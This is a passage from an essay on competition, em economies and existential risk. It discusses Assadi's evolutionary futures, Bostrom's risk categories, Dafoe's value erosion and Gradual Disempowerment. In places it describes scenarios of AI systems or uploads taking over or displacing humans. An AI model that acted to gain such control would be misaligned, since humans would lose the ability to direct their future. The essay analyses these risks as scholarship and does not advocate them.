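Assadi, who wrote his paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, put these possibilities into a general scheme. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. In his historical example, early farmers were less well fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farmland could support more people than the same area of wild land. Farmers therefore usually won the fights over land, and farming spread across the world without anyone deciding that it should.

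In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview about the paper, Assadi said that what matters is what people would have chosen beforehand. Those who end up living in such a future will probably find it quite reasonable, as Hanson expects ems to find theirs.

Assadi thinks at least one of three conditions would have to hold for humanity to avoid an evolutionary future.

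A world government could forbid practices that give an advantage but do harm in the long run. It might form by agreement or by conquest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% as it industrialised, and a country that began with 15% today and made a similar leap might end up with nearly all of it. But no state has ever ruled the world, and this one would have to last a very long time, since even a million years is a small part of the time during which the Earth can support life.

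Strong coordination could work without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places, and the fishers policed the system themselves. Agreements between countries often fail because neither side can prove how strong it is without revealing secrets, or because neither can guarantee that it will keep the agreement later. Assadi suggests that technology could help, through better lie detection, money held as a deposit, or jointly built machines that enforce a treaty. He thinks it is too early to be confident that future technology will help honesty more than deception.

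The third condition is that defence has a strong advantage over attack. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years after farmers had spread across the mainland, because nobody could easily reach them. Groups with uncompetitive values could do the same if defence became easy enough. Eventually, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Shulman's Eudaimonians would need this defensive advantage once they had stopped racing.

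If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability cannot be lower than the probability that they all fail:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others).

It is a lower bound because a condition might hold and still not help. For example, a world government could exist and do nothing about competition. Assadi does not recommend specific numbers, so the ones below are invented.

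| | No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pessimist | 90% | 80% | 80% | 58% |
| Someone undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| An optimist | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |

These figures assume that humanity does not die out or lose control to AI first. If the pessimist thought there was a 25% chance that one of these would happen, the bound would fall to about 43%. To dismiss the danger altogether, a person has to be very confident of one condition or fairly confident of all three.

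The calculation estimates the probability that nobody will choose what the future is like, not the probability that the future will be bad. Hanson could accept the pessimist's figure calmly, since he thinks competition may produce lives worth living. Assadi leaves open how good an evolutionary future would be, but notes that if it fell far enough short of what was possible, it could count as "value erosion", the permanent loss of much of humanity's potential through competition.

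### The risks of a single power

A singleton could fail more completely than any ordinary government. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan on why the global tyranny Bostrom feared could last. Its leaders would have no better-run neighbour to be compared with, and they could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Opposing all change is also simpler than working out which changes are dangerous.

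Ems would make dictatorships more durable. Dictatorships often weaken when officials lose faith or soldiers refuse to fire, but Shulman's em police would be restarted from the same file every day and would never lose faith. The restarts would keep good values from drifting, but they would also prevent bad values from being corrected. Shulman recognised that such police could enforce "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism" as easily as a liberal constitution.

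Even a well-meaning singleton might decay. Assadi mentions Hanson's concern that organisations, laws and software tend to rot as they age. Competition removes the ones that rot, but a world government would have no competitors to replace it.

Bostrom hopes for a singleton that interferes very little, but ems would also be harder to regulate this way than most things. Someone could edit or copy a worker on a private computer, and one hidden clan could double its numbers every few days. To stop this, a singleton would have to inspect computers everywhere. If it only taxed large employers, it could leave people alone, but it might not be able to control the competition.

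Assadi doubts that anyone can do much about the problem today. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, deciding to resist it may not achieve much. He suggests that cooperation between countries may be a more promising goal than a world government. That seems right, at least while nobody knows whether competition would lead somewhere terrible, because countries can withdraw from a treaty that turns out badly, whereas a singleton is meant to be impossible to leave. But a treaty that is easy to leave would not hold back an em economy for long, because the first country to withdraw could outgrow the rest within a year or two.

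## In what sense would this be an existential catastrophe?

An em economy that nobody could restrain would not end intelligent life, and would probably contain far more minds than exist today, at least for a while. Bostrom has nonetheless classed such futures alongside human extinction as existential catastrophes since 2002, and several later writers have followed him. Their reasons differ, and some imply that the outcome would be slightly better than extinction, while others imply that it would be much worse.

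### From whimpers to flawed realisation

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted existential risks into four groups. In a bang, intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a crunch, people survive but never develop into anything more advanced. In a shriek, a more advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation changes gradually and irrevocably until the things people value have disappeared or exist only to a "minuscule degree".

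His main example of a whimper was competition that wears away "our potential or even our core values", and an appendix outlines the argument he developed in his 2004 paper. Ems also appear among the shrieks, in a scenario where a single upload makes itself vastly more intelligent than everyone else, takes over, and shapes the world to suit itself. Ems could therefore ruin the future either by competing without limit or by one of them ending the competition with a complete victory.

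Bostrom expected a whimper to take a long time, but he thought it mattered for present policy because people might soon start a process that nobody could later stop.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, replaced this scheme with one based on technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever have. Under the new scheme, an existential catastrophe occurs if humanity dies out before reaching maturity, survives but never reaches it (which he called permanent stagnation), reaches it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reaches it with good prospects and later loses them.

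Bostrom later reclassified most of what he had called whimpers as flawed realisations. These futures are "dismally" flawed because they achieve only a small part of the value they could have had, and "irremediably" flawed because nobody could feasibly put them right. In an unconsummated realisation, humanity never puts its mature technology to good use. Bostrom's leading example is a world in which unconscious machines have replaced biological minds. He also included worlds whose minds are far less happy than they could have been, and worlds whose minds are very happy but lack some other crucial ingredient. In an ephemeral realisation, things begin well but are bound to get worse. Here he cited Hanson's 1994 essay on uploads for the harm that competition could do in a large population of machine intelligences.

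An em economy would be an ephemeral realisation only if it began well, and an unconsummated one if competition had already removed everything but work by the time technology matured. Either way, Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe requires the harm to be permanent. Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two, and Bostrom wrote that even several million years would be a brief delay before a civilisation started using its resources well. However harsh the em era was, it would therefore be an existential catastrophe only if it determined what came afterwards, for instance by leaving the universe to minds that no longer wanted anything except work.

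### Ems as part of humanity's potential

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, rather than the biological species. Humanity in this sense would survive if ems replaced humans. Bostrom thought that permanently preventing people from changing their biological nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. Hanson could make a similar argument against anyone who wanted to ban ems forever.

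Bostrom also used ems to measure humanity's potential. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, there would be room for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. If minds ran on computers throughout the reachable universe, he estimated that human brain emulations could live at least 10⁵⁴ years in total. A universe full of ems is therefore both his measure of what could be gained and an example of how things could go wrong. The two outcomes might contain similar numbers of ems but would differ in how those ems lived.

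Whether that difference amounts to a catastrophe depends on values as well as facts. Bostrom points out that recognising a flawed realisation requires a judgement about what is valuable, whereas recognising extinction or stagnation does not. He and Hanson could agree about every detail of an em's life and still disagree about whether filling the universe with such lives would waste its potential.

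Bostrom handled this kind of uncertainty by counting an outcome as an existential risk if people could reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad. The em economy easily meets that criterion, and so does a permanent ban on ems, because it might prevent an enormous number of good lives.

### Lost futures, bad lives and empty worlds

Writers who call the em economy a catastrophe may mean that it prevents a much better future, that the workers' lives are worse than never existing, or that nobody conscious is left to benefit. They often don't separate these complaints.

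Bostrom bases his classifications mainly on the lost future. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents the rest of human history. If the lost future is what makes extinction so bad, a disaster that kills nobody but loses most of that future could be almost as bad.

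This argument assumes that something is lost when people who could have had good lives never exist. Hanson accepts something close to this, since he regards never existing as the worst kind of poverty. He and Bostrom therefore disagree more about the quality of em lives than about whether their number matters. Someone who rejects the assumption has less reason to share either Bostrom's alarm or Hanson's enthusiasm for a larger population.

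The treadmill passage in *Superintelligence* describes lives that are bad in themselves, while the story of the outsourcers in Bostrom's 2004 paper describes a world with "nobody there to benefit" from its wealth. Alexander's ascended economy is closer to the second. He called it pointless rather than cruel, which helps explain how he could end his review by treating it as morally neutral.

These complaints lead to different comparisons with extinction. In the table, the best possible future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. The other numbers are invented.

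| What the future contains | Value | Compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Vast numbers of ems whose lives are worth living | 50 | Much better |
| A few good lives, on a small share of the resources | 5 | Slightly better |
| Machines that feel nothing | 0 | About the same |
| Vast numbers of ems whose lives are worse than nothing | −20 | Worse |

Bostrom wrote that his other kinds of existential catastrophe are of "comparable seriousness" to extinction. That fits a future worth 5 or 0, but extinction would be preferable to a future worth −20. He noted that some theories of value allow for conditions much worse than death, and suggested adding a category of "hellish severity" to his chart of risks, but he did not explore it. He also accepted that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. Unlike someone worried only about a lost future, anyone who expects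 a universe of treadmill lives has to take that possibility seriously.

An empty economy might be slightly worse than extinction for another reason. If humans died out, another intelligent species might eventually evolve on Earth, though Bostrom thought this was far from certain. An expanding economy of unconscious machines would probably leave no room for one.

Proof that ems were conscious and happy would answer the complaints that their world was empty or miserable, but not the complaint that a much better one had been possible. This is why Bostrom could describe a world of very happy minds as a flawed realisation.

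### Two ways to be outcompeted

Bostrom distinguished two possible outcomes for eudaemonic agents. Their competitors might gradually take everything they own, until they die out. Or they might survive indefinitely, "perhaps in undiminished numbers", while others grow so much faster that the eudaemonic agents' share of the world's population and wealth keeps shrinking.

In 2004, Bostrom called both outcomes disasters. If the eudaemonic agents survived, he wrote, the disaster would be a "tremendous loss of opportunity", because their competitors would take space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents would otherwise have used for something worthwhile. He had been less sure in 2002, when he wrote that if property rights held almost perfectly, the outcome "may or may not qualify as a whimper", depending on how much potential was lost.

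The earlier wording is more accurate, because a shrinking share is not always a loss. Suppose a thousand galaxies are within reach, and the eudaemonic agents own one of them when the competition starts. The table shows what they might end up with. All the numbers are invented.

| What happens to the other 999 galaxies | Galaxies the eudaemonic agents end up with |
|---|---|
| No competitors exist, and the eudaemonic agents settle them all | 1,000 |
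| Whoever arrives first keeps them, and the competitors are faster | 2 |
| A prior agreement gives half of them to the eudaemonic agents | About 500 |
| Every mind gets an equal share, and the competitors are a thousand times as numerous | 2 |

In all these cases, the eudaemonic agents keep the galaxy they started with. Bostrom's verdict follows if the rest goes to whoever arrives first, as he expected, but not if an agreement gives the eudaemonic agents half, because losing half of the possible value is serious but not dismal in the sense he later defined.

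If the agreement gave every mind an equal share, it would reward copying, just as a guaranteed income for every em would. To protect the eudaemonic agents, the parties would have to fix the shares before mass copying began, or give them to families of copies rather than to individuals.

Competitors might even leave the eudaemonic agents better off. Suppose that on their own the eudaemonic agents could reach only 100 galaxies before the expansion of the universe put the others out of range. If faster competitors reached all thousand and let them have a fifth, they would have 200, twice as many as before, even though their share would have fallen from 100% to 20%. Bostrom accepts such exceptions, for example property-owning robots that feel nothing but increase the total resources available. He wants to maximize the resources that eudaemonic agents have, whatever their share of the total.

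Someone would still have to enforce the agreement. Bostrom thought in 2002 that property would be hard to protect over cosmic distances. In 2004, he suggested that a singleton could do it by giving every settler it sent out a basic desire to obey its laws, and requiring the settlers to pass that desire on to their descendants. An agreement that could bind distant galaxies for billions of years would be very close to a singleton. Property rights and fair shares could therefore prevent the disaster, but probably only with the kind of coordination that Bostrom already thought necessary.

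Protecting what people own today would make little difference to Bostrom's calculation, because almost everything at stake is still unclaimed. He estimated that a civilisation would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain. The comfortable human enclaves that reassured Alexander would preserve a tiny part of that total. Someone who cares mostly about people alive now might think this part is what matters. Bostrom replied that if people could live indefinitely, the amount of life they could have would depend on the resources they controlled, so a small share would leave them worse off too. His reply is weaker for anyone who would be satisfied with a few thousand good years.

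### Value erosion and futures that nobody chose

The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) took the argument beyond ems in *AI Governance*. He started with a familiar problem in technology races, that developers who fear losing to a rival neglect safety. He thought people could likewise neglect anything else they value that makes them less competitive, which he called value erosion. He gave the erosion of privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopolies as possible present-day examples. He thought that in the long run competition could favour countries, companies or AI systems that make bad values permanent.

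Dafoe cited Bostrom's 2004 paper as a discussion of this danger. He also wrote that in Hanson's forecast, most value not adapted to market competition is lost, and added in a note that Hanson tends not to emphasise this. Hanson would probably object to this description, since he expects ems to keep much of what people value and to find their lives worth living.

Dafoe wanted people to look for risks that arise from the way a whole system works. In his comparison, the combustion engine led to urban sprawl and climate change, but it is hard to blame any one person or group for either. An employer who copies a worker willing to accept slightly less pay may be doing nothing outrageous, and stopping that employer would change nothing if others made similar copies.

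His examples also show that value erosion can be far less severe than a catastrophe. Governments can restore privacy or break up monopolies. To count as an existential catastrophe, the loss would have to be enormous and permanent.

Assadi more carefully separates how a future comes about from whether it is good. He writes that his evolutionary future, which almost nobody would have chosen, "need not be a future that is unworthy of being chosen". Bostrom pointed out that even if a reliable genie offered humanity any future it wanted, people could agree on one that was dismally flawed.

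Even so, Assadi thinks an evolutionary future could plausibly be an existential catastrophe. The best possible future might be many times better than a merely good one. Competition has produced many good things, but it would be strange if what spreads fastest were always what is best. If the two differ even somewhat, a future that no one chose could fall drastically short of the best possible one without being bad in itself.

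This argument may prove too much, because if the best future is that much better than a good one, most futures that people chose deliberately would fall drastically short too. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays, the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argue that a future with most of the value it could have is a narrow target, and that even a rich, free and happy society could miss it through a single serious moral mistake.

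This approach separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future will be if it does. If p is the probability of survival and q is the average value of the future given survival, as a fraction of the best possible, the expected value is p × q. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 75% and q is 20%. Making survival certain would add 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 to the expected value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, twelve times as much.

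On these figures, preventing extinction would still leave most of the possible value unrealised. This supports Bostrom's decision to count more than extinction as an existential catastrophe. But it also makes the em economy less distinctive, because a comfortable human future without ems might fall short by almost as much. Competition among ems would be especially dangerous only if it led to a future much worse than the likely alternatives, or much harder to correct.

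Assadi suggests that it might be harder to correct because anyone who later gained the power to stop the competition might already have the values it favoured. In an em economy, saved files of the original people might allow a recovery, but only if someone in power still wanted to run them.

### When the workers were never human

Dafoe's summary of Hanson's book describes "evolved machine agents" who have displaced biological humans, but omits that the machines began as copies of people. That detail matters less as the discussion turns to AI systems, which companies can also copy cheaply and can train for work without scanning anyone's brain.

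*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies much of the older argument to such systems. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI planning to seize power. Companies would replace workers and managers with cheaper AI, governments would come to depend on taxes from AI profits rather than people's wages, and those who resisted would lose out to those who did not. The paper cites *The Age of Em* on how easily AI workers can be copied and improved, and Alexander's 2016 writing on the idea that some AI systems might effectively own themselves.

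Part of their case is that economies currently serve people reasonably well because businesses need people as workers and customers. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of the economy and consumer spending about 70%. This dependence gives people influence even when they do not try to use it. Past governments and economies have treated people terribly, but because they still depended on human labour, they could not neglect basic human needs forever, and AI could remove that limit.

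Workers in an em economy would still have human minds, and employers would need to keep those minds functioning well enough to work. This might guarantee the workers very little, as Alexander's account of edited ems suggests, but AI workers might have no human needs at all.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, which correspond closely to Bostrom's two ways of being outcompeted. In the relative case, people might become richer through investments or state payments while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues call even the relative case "an enormous loss of human potential", because people could no longer direct most resources towards their own ends.

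That conclusion needs the same test as Bostrom's. People with a small share of a vast economy might be able to do much more than they can now. Their loss would be enormous only if they could otherwise have controlled much more, or if losing influence left them unable to protect what they had. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing influence would have this effect, since whoever gained economic power could use it to change the law and public opinion.

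Kulveit and colleagues measure the loss by how well the economy and the state satisfy what humans want, without judging whether those wants are ethical. By that standard, humans would have lost control even if the machines that replaced them were flourishing. Bostrom, by contrast, would count a future without biological humans as a success if it contained enough conscious minds with good lives.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out people's ability to fight back. He thinks they describe many pressures that reinforce one another but omit those that would slow the process, such as protest, political conflict or a change in public attitudes. People respond to expectations as well as events. In his example, customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of advanced AI might likewise cause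 social upheaval before the technology arrives.

This makes it less likely that humans would lose power without resisting, but their resistance could still fail. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that economic pressure could weaken the political and cultural means of resistance. Ems would make resistance harder once copying was under way, because humans would have only weeks or months to react and employers could choose ems who did not object. Jedlička's point therefore applies best to the period before anyone makes the first copies.

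Each complaint also applies differently if AI replaces ems. With ems, the worry about an empty world concerns a late stage, after engineers have replaced much of the copied brain. AI workers might lack consciousness from the start, so the world could end up empty without anyone having removed consciousness from them.

If the workers are AIs rather than ems, doubt about their consciousness also weakens the argument from bad lives. An overworked em would have a human mind, and people know what exhaustion is like for a human mind. They know much less about what would make an AI's existence bad, or whether anything could. The argument from a lost future hardly changes, since it depends on what happens to the resources rather than on the kind of worker.

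Hanson's appeal to parents is also weaker for AI systems. An em remembers a human childhood, and the parents disowning it might recognise it as a particular person. An AI that learned from human writing inherits something from humans but was never human. How much this matters depends on why one cares about descent. Bostrom's definition covers any intelligent life that originates on Earth. He also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought that people owe some loyalty to the human future as a shared project, including its search for knowledge and artistic traditions. Ems could continue that project as people who had already taken part in it, whereas AI systems would continue it only if they had reason to care about it or if humans could still direct them.

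If AI workers feel nothing, an economy run by them could be excellent for humans who owned it and kept control. Human control therefore matters far more than it would in an economy of ems, where the workers would have interests too. But if people wrongly assume that AI workers feel nothing, they could keep control of the economy and still create an enormous number of bad lives. If they instead hand everything over to machines that only seem conscious, believing this to be generous, they could bring about Bostrom's empty world.
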